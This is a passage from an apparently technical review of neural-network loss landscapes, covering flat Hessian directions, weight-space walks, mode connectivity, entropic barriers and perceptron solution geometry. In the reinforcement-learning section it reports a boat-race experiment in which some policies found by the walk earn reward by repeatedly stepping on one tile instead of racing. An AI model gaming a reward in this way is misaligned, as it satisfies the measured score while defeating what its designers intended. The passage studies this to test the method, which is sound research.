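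To do this, they switched on the non-linearity gradually. Their units pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative inputs by 1 − ε, so the units are linear at ε = 0 and become ReLU units at ε = 1. At each ε, they used the network's own outputs as the targets, so the weights fit exactly. Of the 400 zero eigenvalues, the 20 that come from rescaling single hidden units stayed at zero. Nearly all the others grew in proportion to ε², up to ε = 1.

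At an exact fit, the curvature along a unit direction u is the squared length of Ju. If u is a symmetry direction of the linear network, Ju is zero at ε = 0 and grows in proportion to ε, so the curvature grows as ε². At ε = 0.1, these eigenvalues are about 1% of their values in the ReLU network. The argument doesn't guarantee that they are small at ε = 1, but the measured spectrum still had a small gap between the large eigenvalues and the bulk.

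The ReLU eigenvectors also largely kept the linear network's separation between symmetry directions and steep directions. Kühn and Rosenow measured how much of each eigenvector's squared length lay in the 400-dimensional space of linear symmetries. A random vector would have a share of about 87%. The measured share was close to 100% in the bulk and close to zero for the steep directions, apart from a few outliers that arise because ReLU activations are positive on average. The separation was weaker in a network with two hidden layers, where the share for the steep directions levelled off near 20% and many eigenvalues departed from the ε² law before ε = 1.

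The test on real data used a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 10 outputs, trained on CIFAR-10. It has 410,880 weights and reached 53% test accuracy, which is normal for such a plain network. For comparison, a second network had the same weights but no ReLUs. The images were whitened so that the 100 directions in which they vary most had equal variance and the rest had much less. Ten class scores give nine constraints per image, so the predicted number of curved directions was 100 × 9 = 900.

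The 900 steepest eigenvectors of the ReLU network lay mostly within the predicted space, apart from nine outliers. Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the top 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered 95% of that space's 900 dimensions. The remaining 405,880 eigenvectors account for the other 5%, so on average they must lie almost entirely in the predicted flat space. Random vectors would too, since the flat space contains 99.8% of all dimensions. The evidence for the theory therefore comes from its prediction of the steep directions. Without whitening, the coverage fell to 88% and the sharp change near the 900th eigenvalue disappeared.

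They call the flat space of 409,980 dimensions the "symmetry subspace", but only 32,768 of its dimensions, about 8%, are invertible changes of hidden coordinates. Another 350,336, or 85%, are changes to the first layer's weights that can add information to the hidden activity without changing the predictions. This is possible because, in the linear copy, the first hidden layer affects the predictions through only nine combinations of its 128 units. The other 119 dimensions of its activity have no effect, so they can carry information about the image that the layer previously discarded. Most of the rest, 26,748 dimensions, affect the predictions only through the low-variance parts of the images.

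So even if nearly all flat directions belong to this space, the network's internal activity can change a lot along them. It is uncertain how far the result extends to modern architectures, because the trained network was small, fully connected and not exactly at a minimum. The one convolutional example was linear and one-dimensional, with a kernel of 11 weights. Kühn and Rosenow expect the same mechanism in the fully connected blocks of transformers.

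### Walking along flat directions

Huang and colleagues tried to find out what changes by moving along the flat directions and examining the networks they reached. A single long step would leave the low-loss region, because the region bends. Their method, Hessian Null Space Continuation, therefore repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a small step in the approximate null space.
2. Take a few gradient steps on the output-matching loss, to restore the original outputs.
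3. Accept the new weights if this loss, or in some experiments the task loss, is below a ceiling. Otherwise undo the step and try a smaller one.
4. Recompute the flat directions at the new weights, either regularly or after a rejected step.

In the two-weight network, the flat step from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) gives a loss of 0.00005. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 then moves the weights to about (1.1045, 0.9055) and reduces the loss to about 8 × 10⁻⁹. The flat direction at this new point is (1.1045, −0.9055), slightly rotated from the original direction of (1, −1). Repeating these two steps follows the hyperbola, and every network on it computes the same function.

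An undirected walk chooses its direction at random within the approximate null space. A steered walk follows the gradient of some other quantity, such as the difference between the new network's hidden activity and the original's. To limit changes in the network's outputs, the method multiplies the gradient's component along each Hessian eigenvector by 1/(1 + h/μ), where h is the eigenvalue and μ the flatness threshold. A component with h = μ keeps half its size, and one with h = 100μ keeps about 1%.

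In tests on a small recurrent network, a steered walk without this projection destroyed the network's performance within a few dozen steps, even though the restoration steps continued. Restoration alone corrects only part of the damage. In one test with large steps, twelve restoration steps per cycle reduced the final task loss from 6.6 to 3.6 times the original network's.

The choice of loss matters too, because directions with little curvature in the task loss can still have a slope. Huang and colleagues followed the flat direction with the steepest slope for 300 steps. The task loss rose roughly tenfold when they tried to preserve the loss itself, but stayed within 10% of its original value when they preserved the network's outputs instead.

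### Memory in a recurrent network

The recurrent network had 64 tanh units and 4,611 weights. At each time step, it computed its hidden activity from the current input and its previous hidden activity. It received pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to output the last pulse on each one, so it needed to remember which of eight possible combinations was current. After ordinary training, it stored each combination as a fixed point, a pattern of hidden activity that stays the same when no input arrives. The eight fixed points formed the corners of a cube.

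In the undirected walk that Huang and colleagues examined most closely, all eight fixed points disappeared. The new network's hidden activity kept moving during periods without input, but it stayed within one of eight regions. Most of the movement was in directions that don't affect the outputs, so the outputs stayed stable. Two kinds of steered walk also changed the number of fixed points, and they moved the weights less than the undirected walk did.

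The undirected walks used a lenient definition of flatness. Their cut-off, 10⁻³ of the largest eigenvalue, counts 95.8% of this network's directions as flat, while a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ would count 36.9%. The walks also let the task loss rise to 0.01, whereas the original training continued until it fell below 0.00005. All the networks still answered correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but some may count as solutions only under a much higher loss threshold than the one used in the original training.

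Huang and colleagues checked whether the higher loss of the steered walks explained the differences. They resumed ordinary training from the walks' endpoints for 8,000 steps. The loss fell, but the networks moved only a short distance and remained as different from the original as before. The networks could therefore reach low loss without returning to the original solution.

They also steered a walk to shrink the outgoing weights of as many units as possible. Afterwards they could delete 53 of the 64 units, and the remaining 11 still performed the task perfectly. The original network made mistakes after the first deletion they tried.

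The endpoints matched the original network on ordinary inputs, but unusual inputs revealed further differences. With weaker pulses than in training, the undirected endpoint and one kind of steered endpoint lost accuracy before the original did. With stronger pulses, only the undirected endpoint lost accuracy.

### Representations in a vision transformer

Huang and colleagues next tested ViT-S/16, a vision transformer with 22 million weights that classifies an image by splitting it into patches and combining information from them. They changed the weights to make its hidden activity different while keeping its 1,000 class scores nearly constant on 512 photographs.

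They measured the difference with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities that two networks assign to the same images. CKA is 1 if the patterns match apart from a scaling factor, and 0 if they are unrelated. The walk reduced the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original. By the end, the weights had changed by 1.3% in norm, and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, had fallen by less than 1%. Yet the new network was less similar to the original than any of seven separately trained models, or even an untrained vision transformer.

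The 512 images give 512,000 scores to match. Even if each score is an independent constraint, more than 97% of the directions in a 22-million-dimensional space leave the scores on those images unchanged to first order. The important test is therefore how the networks behave on other images. Huang and colleagues checked ordinary ImageNet images, a second ImageNet test set, artistic renditions and sketches. They measured whether the new and original networks got the same images right, corrected for chance agreement. Agreement was near 0.8 on all four sets, where 1 would be perfect. This was generally at least as good as the agreement of networks made by repeating the original's final training stage with a different random seed.

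They also ruled out general damage as the cause, because random weight noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98.

A second set of walks, steered towards changing which images the network represents as nearest neighbours, preserved the original network's behaviour less well. The new networks made the same prediction as the original on about 85% of ordinary ImageNet images but only about 60% of sketches, and they agreed with it less than the networks with a different random seed did. How well a walk preserves the network's function thus depends on how the walk is set up. Using more images to hold the outputs fixed preserved the behaviour better and let the walks go further before they reached the loss ceiling.

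Matching the loss leaves much more freedom than matching the scores. The table gives the share of the 512 labelled ImageNet images in a separate comparison on which the top prediction stayed the same.

| Quantity held fixed | Number of constraints | Same prediction at CKA 0.8 | Same prediction at CKA 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 91.6% | 87.5% |
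| Average loss | 1 | 83.1% | 79.3% |

If only the average loss is fixed, a network can make new errors on some images as long as it improves on others. Most arguments about solution sets concern this larger set of networks, defined by average loss, in which networks with different weights can easily give different answers.

### Policies with the same return

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions and receives rewards, whose total is the return. Huang and colleagues changed the walk to keep an estimate of the policy's return constant, rather than its outputs, while steering towards different actions. The estimate reuses recorded actions and weights each one according to how likely the new policy is to choose it.

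One policy controlled an artificial fly that had to find the source of an odour carried by the wind. Under the original policy, the fly headed straight upwind into the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. Under the policy that the walk found, it followed the edge of the plume and swept less, and the return was at least as high. The new policy also did better under conditions absent from training. It sometimes succeeded when the odour was sparse or the wind noisy, while the original failed every time. When the wind changed direction mid-flight, the new policy reached the source more than twice as often as the original. By step 20 of the walk, however, performance had collapsed under every condition, including the training one.

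The boat race was a test of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. An agent on a small square track earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The points are meant to reward going round the track, but the agent can also earn them by repeatedly stepping on and off one tile. Huang and colleagues trained ten policies on the true goal, clockwise progress, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then ran walks that preserved the points rather than clockwise progress. Three of the ten ended with policies that stepped on and off a single tile and made no progress.

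The three runs show that the walk can move from an intended behaviour to an unintended one while keeping the points roughly the same. They are not evidence that the method finds obscure exploits, because the researchers already knew about this one. They had trained on the true goal because policies trained on the points find the exploit on their own.

In a third task, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run. After 19 steps of the walk, it ran with a different leg rhythm and a similar return. Changing the policy's actions by the same amount in random directions reduced the return by more than half, so the return depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

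### Different coordinates or a different mechanism

Two networks can have a low CKA score even when they compute their answers in the same way. In a layer of 100 ReLU units whose activities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network computing the same function by the same steps. But that unit now dominates the similarities between inputs, and the CKA between the old and new layers is about 0.10. CKA is unaffected by rotations and uniform changes of scale, but not by other invertible changes of coordinates.

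A rescaling this extreme would probably change the vision transformer's weights by much more than 1.3%. But the objection is stronger for the last layer. The network computes its class scores by multiplying its final features z by a matrix W and adding constants. If the new network has features z′ and matrix W′ and gives the same scores, then Wz and W′z′ differ only by constants. W′ can have full column rank because there are 1,000 scores and only 384 features, and if it does, z′ is a linear function of z plus constants. A fall in CKA between the two final layers would then reflect only a change of coordinates. The scores actually match only approximately, so features that barely affect them could change more freely. Earlier layers also have more freedom because non-linear processing follows them.

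The nearest-neighbour score has the same weakness, since stretching one coordinate can change which images are closest. Brain-Score, which measures how well a network's features predict recordings from the monkey visual system, has it too. Huang and colleagues varied this score from 0.618 to 0.719 in one model while keeping at least 94% of the model's top predictions. On images and recording sites not used to steer the score, the range was 0.039. Brain-Score is sensitive to the choice of coordinates because it uses partial least squares with 25 components, whereas ordinary linear regression would give the same predictions after any invertible change of coordinates.

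Huang and colleagues acknowledge that symmetries can reorganise hidden activity without changing the function. They argue that their solutions differ in more than this, citing changes in dynamics, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and strategy in the recurrent networks and reinforcement-learning policies. The vision experiment shows that similarity scores can change greatly while a network's predictions barely do, which is a problem for anyone who uses such scores to infer that two networks work alike. It doesn't establish that the networks classify images by a new mechanism.

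The recurrent networks provide the best evidence for new mechanisms. An invertible change of coordinates takes each fixed point to a fixed point, so it can't turn a network with eight fixed points into one with none. One of the two steering measures, dynamical similarity analysis, already allows for such coordinate changes. A change of coordinates also can't explain how 11 units came to do what 64 had done, or why the networks respond differently to weak pulses. Small errors could cause some of the differences on unusual inputs, but they are less likely to explain the loss of all the fixed points.

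The policies clearly behave differently, which a change of coordinates could not cause. But these walks were not designed to keep the function the same. They show that a reward allows several behaviours, but not whether different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

The results of Kühn and Rosenow are compatible with all of this. Their theory concerns the directions in which the outputs barely change near one point, while a walk covers many points and can end far from the first. Their count also suggests a check for the vision transformer, which is to fit a linear map from the old hidden activity to the new and test it on other images. A good fit would mean that the walk had mostly changed coordinates, but a poor fit would not prove that the mechanism was new, because most of the flat directions in Kühn and Rosenow's network add activity that the later layers ignore. One would also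 have to show that the later layers use the new activity, for example by removing it and seeing whether the predictions change.

### Steered walks and typical solutions

A steered walk can show that a low-loss region contains an unusual network, but not that such networks are common there. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, a random point is typically only about 0.01 above or below the equator, and almost none of the surface is near the pole. A walk steered upwards along the surface still reaches the pole, at height 1.

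Huang and colleagues mapped ten original recurrent networks, forty more that they trained independently, and the networks from their walks. By CKA, all the trained networks were close together, and the steered walks went far beyond them. The undirected walks ended about as far from their starting points as separately trained networks are from one another. The very large differences in CKA therefore came from steering, but the undirected walk that lost its fixed points shows that a random direction can also change the dynamics. Even an undirected walk isn't a random draw from the low-loss region, because it starts from a trained network and keeps roughly to one direction.

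For the vision transformer, the noise test comes closest to an unsteered comparison. Random changes that lowered accuracy as much as the walk did left CKA above 0.98, so most nearby networks of similar accuracy may represent images much as the original does. But random noise also moves the weights along steep directions, so accuracy falls to the permitted limit before the weights have moved far along the flat ones. An unsteered walk confined to the flat directions would better test how much a typical solution near the trained network differs from it.

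## Isolated solutions, connecting paths and barriers

A walk along flat directions stays in the low-loss region where it started, so it can't reach solutions in other regions. The Hessian can't reveal those solutions either, because it describes the loss only near one point. Researchers look for them by training several networks and measuring the loss along paths between them.

### Equal curvature, different spacing

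Consider a loss with a single weight x,

L(x) = sin²(kx) / (2k²),

where k is a positive constant. The loss is zero wherever kx is a multiple of π, so neighbouring solutions are π/k apart. Between them it rises to 1/(2k²). The second derivative is cos(2kx), which equals 1 at every solution whatever the value of k.

| k | Curvature at each solution | Distance between solutions | Highest loss between them | Solutions from −10 to 10 |
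|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 31.4 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.14 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.314 | 0.005 | 63 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0314 | 0.00005 | 637 |

The curvature at x = 0 is the same for every row and for the parabola ½x², which has a single minimum. Whether the solutions are separate also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the solution set is a series of separate short intervals for k = 1, but the whole line for k = 10.

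Flat directions don't show how many separate pieces the solution set has. If we add a second weight y that has no effect on the loss, the solutions become parallel lines, and the Hessian on each line has eigenvalues 1 and 0. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 correctly gives the direction of the line, but the Hessian is the same whether there is one line or a thousand.

A limit on how fast the curvature changes would rule out other minima nearby, but a Hessian spectrum doesn't provide such a limit. If the third derivative never exceeds M in size, the gradient can't return to zero within a distance of 2/M from a minimum with curvature 1. For the sine loss, M is 2k, so no other minimum lies within 1/k, which is about a third of the actual distance between minima.

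### Finding a curved path

In 2018, groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, recounts that such a path could consist of just a few straight segments joined end to end.

Draxler's method treats the path as an elastic band. It places several intermediate networks, called pivots, on the straight line between two trained ones. It lowers the loss at each pivot by moving the pivot at right angles to the path, while imaginary springs hold neighbouring pivots together. Wherever the loss between two pivots is above a threshold, the method adds another pivot.

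Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that a simpler procedure worked as well. They divided the straight line into segments, and at each division point they minimised the loss within the hyperplane perpendicular to the line. They then joined the resulting points. On the hyperbola ab = 1, moving the midpoint between (2, ½) and (½, 2) at right angles to the line leads to (1, 1), which fits exactly. The highest loss on the new two-segment path is about 0.008, compared with 0.16 on the straight line.

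A path search gives an upper limit on the loss one has to cross between two solutions, because a better path may exist. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that they are disconnected. Even the upper limit holds only if the search checks the path finely enough. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) build a path from a straight line plus ten sine waves of adjustable size and evaluate the loss at 50 points. For the sine loss with k = 1, 50 evenly spaced points from 0 to 49π would all land on solutions and miss a barrier of 0.5. Real loss surfaces are unlikely to line up so neatly with the sampling, but a narrow ridge could still fall between two points.

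In some cases, theory guarantees a path. Yunis describes an argument from 2019 by Kuditipudi and colleagues for networks with spare capacity, which moves one solution into unused units and then shifts gradually to the other. The five-weight network provides a small example. Take a₁ and a₂ as the weights into the two hidden units, b₁ and b₂ as the weights out of them, and leave the bias at zero. The solution (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) uses only the first unit, and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) uses only the second. The path between them has three steps:

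1. Raise a₂ from 0 to 1. The output stays the same because b₂ is zero.
2. Lower b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising b₂ from 0 to 1. Both units now have the same activity, so only the sum of b₁ and b₂ matters.
3. Lower a₁ to 0, which has no effect because b₁ is zero.

The loss is zero throughout. Unlike the rotation that joined these two points earlier, this path also works for tanh units.

### Straight paths and matched neurons

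Two networks show linear mode connectivity when the straight line between their weights has low loss. The usual measure is the barrier. For networks θ_A and θ_B and a position t between 0 and 1, it is the largest value of

L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)].

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses this version, while *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint losses. If the loss rises linearly from 0 at one endpoint to 1 at the other, the first definition gives a barrier of 0 and the second gives ½. The two definitions give the same barrier when the endpoints have equal loss, and *BUMP* applies its definition only to networks with nearly equal losses.

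Independently trained networks usually have a high barrier between them, partly because their hidden units are in different orders. At the midpoint between the networks (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ is ½ instead of 1, and the loss on the two training examples is 0.125. Swapping the second network's hidden units makes it identical to the first, which removes the barrier.

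In larger networks, researchers use weight matching, which looks for the reordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights closest to the other's. Finding the best reordering for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the usual algorithm reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats.

*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2022 conjecture that independently trained solutions all lie in one approximately convex low-loss region once their neurons are suitably reordered, so straight low-loss paths would join them. Ainsworth and colleagues then found reorderings that reduced the loss barrier to zero in wide networks. According to Yunis, the barrier didn't fall to zero in standard ResNets. Width may matter as much as reordering. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, widening the networks steadily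 improved the model made by averaging their weights, until it performed as well as the originals without any reordering.

Two networks can have zero barrier after matching even if no straight low-loss path joins the originals, because matching replaces one network with a copy elsewhere in weight space that computes the same function. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches of the hyperbola, with a barrier of ½ between them. Changing both signs of the second solution turns it into the first and removes the barrier, but the two branches remain separate. The matched result shows how similar two networks are when symmetries are ignored, but it doesn't show whether the full solution set is connected.

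### Barriers between transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than simple networks. Reordering their attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, doesn't change the network's output. Each head compares tokens using two matrices, and multiplying one by any invertible matrix has no effect if the other is adjusted to compensate. Heads and other layers also write to a shared vector, the residual stream. Rotating its coordinates throughout the network has no effect if the weights that read from and write to it are rotated to match.

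Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that reordering units often left a barrier between transformers. Using a wider set of symmetries, they reported the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models. One of their methods starts with weight matching, then adjusts the symmetry transformations by gradient descent to reduce the loss of networks on the line between the two endpoints.

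Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, match two networks by transforming both instead of only one. They report near-zero barriers on WikiText for language models with 160 million weights. ViT-L, a large vision transformer, kept ImageNet accuracy above 69% along the whole path. Small barriers remained between language models with billions of weights. Straight paths between unmatched networks still typically fail to keep the loss low, according to the review of earlier work in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026).

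Continuous symmetries can provide a path between the original networks. Gradually rotating the residual stream leaves the function unchanged throughout, so the path can follow the rotation first and then the straight line. Reordering heads or hidden units is a discrete change, so connecting the networks before and after it requires a separate path, such as the one through spare capacity.

These methods also search a large space for a favourable alignment. A residual stream with 1,000 dimensions can rotate in 499,500 independent ways, and each head adds further symmetries. The remaining barrier is the lowest the search could find, and it may be far below the barrier between two randomly chosen copies of the same networks.

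### Networks that share their early training

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a short time, copied it, and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. When they made the copies late enough in training, straight low-loss paths joined the finished networks without any need to match their neurons first.

Yunis extended the test from pairs to larger groups, using several image classifiers and a regression network. He sampled random weighted averages of the finished copies. When the copies had split late enough, these averages almost always had a lower training loss than the copies, while random perturbations of a copy almost always had a higher one. The low-loss region was also high-dimensional. With 300 copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, the weighted averages could span at most 299 dimensions, and Yunis found no evidence that they spanned fewer.

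Yunis tracked the ratio of the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue to its largest throughout the training of these networks. The ratio was almost always negative and small, and it did not visibly change at the point after which two copies would end up connected by a straight line instead of separated by a barrier. He acknowledges that sparse measurements could have missed a change.

He also compared the copies' predictions on the training data. Where the networks didn't fit the data perfectly, only a fraction of correct predictions were common to all copies in a connected group, and fewer still were common to several groups. This shows that the copies are not the same function in different coordinates. The size of this overlap is a poor measure of how much they differ, however, because it shrinks as more networks are compared. If 20 networks each get 95% of examples right and their errors are independent,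 all 20 will be right on only 36%.

### Intersecting wedges

Fort and Jastrzebski proposed a geometric model that explains why curved paths between solutions can keep the loss low when straight ones don't. The model treats the low-loss set as a union of very high-dimensional sheets called wedges. Each wedge is long in most directions and thin in the remaining few, called the short directions. Two solutions usually lie on different wedges, and a straight line between them leaves both. A low-loss path follows one wedge until it meets the other, then turns onto it.

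In three dimensions, the coordinate planes can serve as wedges, with the distance to the nearest plane as the loss. The points (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) lie on different planes, and their midpoint, (½, 1, ½), has a loss of ½. The loss is zero along the two straight segments that connect the points through (0, 1, 0), where the planes meet. Each plane has one short direction, so their intersection has two. If each wedge has s short directions, two wedges meet in a region with about 2s. With a million weights and 300 short directions per wedge, that region has about 999,400 long directions.

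The model assumes that the wedges intersect, so finding paths between pairs of solutions is only weak evidence for the model. Many dimensions don't guarantee an intersection, as the parallel lines in the sine example show. The model's other predictions are better tests. On a small convolutional network, Fort and Jastrzebski measured how a low-loss path departs from the straight line between its ends. The departures pointed in similar directions within each half of the path, but those in one half were nearly perpendicular to those in the other, as the model predicts for a path that changes wedges midway. There were also more short directions in the middle of the path than at its ends, where there were about 300.

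They then looked for low-loss surfaces joining more than two solutions. An m-connector is an m-dimensional surface through m + 1 solutions, so an ordinary path is a 1-connector. To build one, they started from weighted averages of the solutions and minimised the loss in directions perpendicular to the surface those averages form. They found connectors up to m = 10, and the number of short directions in the middle of a connector grew with m, again as predicted.

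This is stronger evidence than paths between pairs, because a chain of separate paths could connect the solutions without forming a surface. The experiments used small networks, at most a dozen solutions, and standard image datasets, mostly with images 28 or 32 pixels on a side. They support describing the solutions that training finds as intersecting sheets, but they don't show how many other solutions exist elsewhere.

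### Entropic barriers

Low-loss paths connect many solutions, but noisy training rarely drifts along them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) attributes this to changes in curvature along the paths.

Their simplest model has one steep direction x and one flat direction y, with loss

V(x, y) = ½κ(y)x².

The loss is zero everywhere on the line x = 0, but the curvature κ across the line depends on the position y. If random noise of strength T keeps disturbing the weights, then at a given y, x fluctuates around zero with variance T/κ(y). Away from the line, the loss has a slope of ½κ′(y)x² in the y direction, which averages to ½Tκ′(y)/κ(y). The weights therefore drift towards lower curvature, as though there were an additional loss of ½T ln κ(y). (The paper omits the factor of ½.) Physicists call this an entropic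 force, because it arises from the weights having more room to fluctuate where the curvature is low.

After a long time, the probability of finding the weights near y is proportional to 1/√κ(y). Quadrupling the curvature in one steep direction only halves this probability, but the factors from different directions multiply. If the curvature in each of 100 steep directions doubles in the middle of a path, the probability there is lower by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, even though the loss is the same. Training could cross the middle without increasing the loss but would almost never do so in practice, so a connected solution set can behave like several separate basins.

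To test this in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Each run lasted 200 epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 256 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. They joined the solutions using Draxler's method and measured curvature along the paths in three ways:

- the largest Hessian eigenvalue, by power iteration
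- the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is built from gradients of the network's log-probabilities and approximates the Hessian near a minimum
- the leading part of the spectrum, from the same gradients on 1,024 training examples

All three measures rose sharply away from the endpoints. The loss often fell slightly after the first pivot and then stayed nearly constant, while the curvature continued to rise.

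They next started networks partway along a path and trained them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of data. After every 15 steps, they moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.02, the networks drifted back towards the nearer endpoint, even where this slightly raised the loss. Smaller batches and higher learning rates sped up the drift, as the theory predicts, because both increase the noise. Adam and SGD with momentum responded more strongly than plain SGD.

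The projection is a serious limitation. Without it, the networks left the path in other directions, so the experiment measures only the push along one path and doesn't show that ordinary training would return to the endpoint. The path-finding method may also favour sharp paths. The endpoints had 200 epochs of noisy training to reach flatter regions, while the pivots had only 25 epochs in the standard schedule, and the springs reduce the effect of noise on the pivots.

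Straight paths provide a partial check, since they involve no path optimisation. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated Frankle's experiment with ResNet-20, splitting the training runs at different epochs. They compared the highest and lowest values along each straight path, for both the loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue. For early splits, the loss varied more, but for later splits the loss barrier had mostly gone while a rise in curvature remained. A deeper network, ResNet-110, behaved similarly on CIFAR-100. These results make it less likely that the path-finding method caused the rise in curvature, but Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that neither method samples typical low-loss paths.

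Curvature can be lowest in the middle of a path, as it is at (1, 1) on the hyperbola between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). Noise of constant strength would then push the weights towards the middle. Every point on this path gives the same function, so entropic forces can separate or favour weight settings that differ only by a symmetry. An entropic barrier between two solutions is therefore no evidence that they work differently.

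Di Carlo and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that such barriers might prevent training from reaching solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data.

### The geometry of perceptron solutions

Whether solutions are sparse or structured can be determined mathematically for the binary perceptron, whose weights are all +1 or −1. With N weights and random labels, solutions exist when there are fewer than about 0.833N examples. With 1,000 weights and 500 examples, an average of 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible weight settings are solutions.

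The typical solutions are both isolated and far apart. Moving from one to any other requires flipping a number of weights proportional to N. Physicists compare this arrangement to a golf course, with small holes scattered over a wide, flat surface. A search algorithm can't detect that it is close to a solution until it reaches one.

Physicists use the local entropy to study the rare dense clusters of solutions that algorithms reach. They count the solutions that differ from a given one in a fraction d of the weights, take the logarithm, and divide by N. A typical solution has no others around it at small values of d. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a calculation that weights each solution by its number of neighbours raised to a power y. Raising y moves the calculation from typical solutions to those with many neighbours. When y is chosen to pick out the densest clusters, the local entropy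 is positive at all small distances, so the number of nearby solutions grows exponentially with N. The number of solutions at the centres of these clusters grows more slowly than exponentially.

When the number of examples grows past about 0.77N, the calculation becomes inconsistent, and researchers conjecture that the densest clusters break into disconnected pieces. Between 0.77N and 0.833N, exponentially many solutions still exist, but the known efficient algorithms should fail to find them. If another binary perceptron supplies the labels, the corresponding thresholds are about 1.1N and 1.25N, and above the second, that perceptron's weights are the only solution. Most of these results come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is often accurate but not rigorous.

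Adding weights makes learning easier but doesn't remove the isolated solutions. Zecchina and Perrupato review the case of a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and binary weights in the second. With enough weights for a given number of examples, the dense clusters merge into a large connected structure, and algorithms learn successfully. Most solutions are still isolated, and there are exponentially many of them. These isolated solutions generalise poorly, and algorithms that search for them take exponentially long.

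Trained networks are therefore a biased sample of the solution set, and more training runs don't correct the bias. If isolated solutions outnumber clustered ones by 10²⁰ to one but training reaches only the clustered ones, someone who studied a million trained networks would see only clustered solutions and conclude that all solutions have many neighbours. The proportions are unknown for networks with continuous weights, many of which have symmetries that rule out strictly isolated solutions. But the same selection applies, because researchers usually measure the Hessian at trained weights.

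### Solutions from different optimisers

If training favours some solutions over others, different training methods may favour different ones. Yu and Morozov compared SGD, using batches of 64 images, with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent changes in the gradient and uses the full training set at each step. They trained four small networks on handwritten digits: a fully connected classifier, a convolutional one, a recurrent one and an autoencoder. For each network and method, they started from 75 random initialisations and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They also saved each run's weights when the loss on test images was lowest.

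L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD, but their best test losses were similar. The L-BFGS weights were also larger and more spread out. Yu and Morozov then searched for curved low-loss paths between 300 random pairs from each set of solutions and recorded the highest loss on each path. The highest loss was lower on paths between SGD solutions in every network except the autoencoder, both for the weights with the lowest test loss and for those from longer training.

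The result shows that the apparent connectedness of the solution set depends on how one samples it. The two methods differ in their use of curvature, their noise and their choice of step size, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. Larger weights alone may also raise the peaks. Under cross-entropy, multiplying all the scores by ten makes the loss from confident mistakes about ten times as large, so the same errors in the middle of a path produce a higher peak. Yu and Morozov also didn't match hidden units before searching for paths, so some of the paths may connect networks that differ mainly in the order of their units.

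They interpret the lower barriers as evidence that SGD finds flatter minima. But they didn't measure the Hessian, and barrier height is a poor proxy for curvature. In the sine example, the barrier falls from 50 to 0.00005 as k rises from 0.1 to 100, while the curvature at every minimum stays at 1.

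## What random directions, slices and subspaces can show

Researchers can look beyond the solutions that training finds by moving a network's weights in random directions and measuring the loss. But a random direction mixes all the Hessian's eigenvectors, so the curvature along it is close to the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This average can hide thousands of directions with unusual curvature.

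### Curvature along a random direction

Let v be a random unit direction, and let cᵢ be its component along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian, whose eigenvalue is hᵢ. The curvature along v is

vᵀHv = Σ hᵢcᵢ².

Each cᵢ² averages 1/n, so the mean curvature is tr(H)/n, the average of the eigenvalues.

The variance needs two more averages. For a random direction, cᵢ⁴ averages 3/(n(n + 2)), and cᵢ²cⱼ² averages 1/(n(n + 2)) for two different eigenvectors. The square of vᵀHv therefore averages [2tr(H²) + tr(H)²]/(n(n + 2)). Subtracting the squared mean gives

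Var(vᵀHv) = 2/(n + 2) · [tr(H²)/n − (tr(H)/n)²].

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the eigenvalues. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), where the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, the curvature along a random direction has mean 1 and variance ½. With a million weights, the factor 2/(n + 2) makes the variance of the curvature tiny, so nearly all random directions have almost the same curvature.

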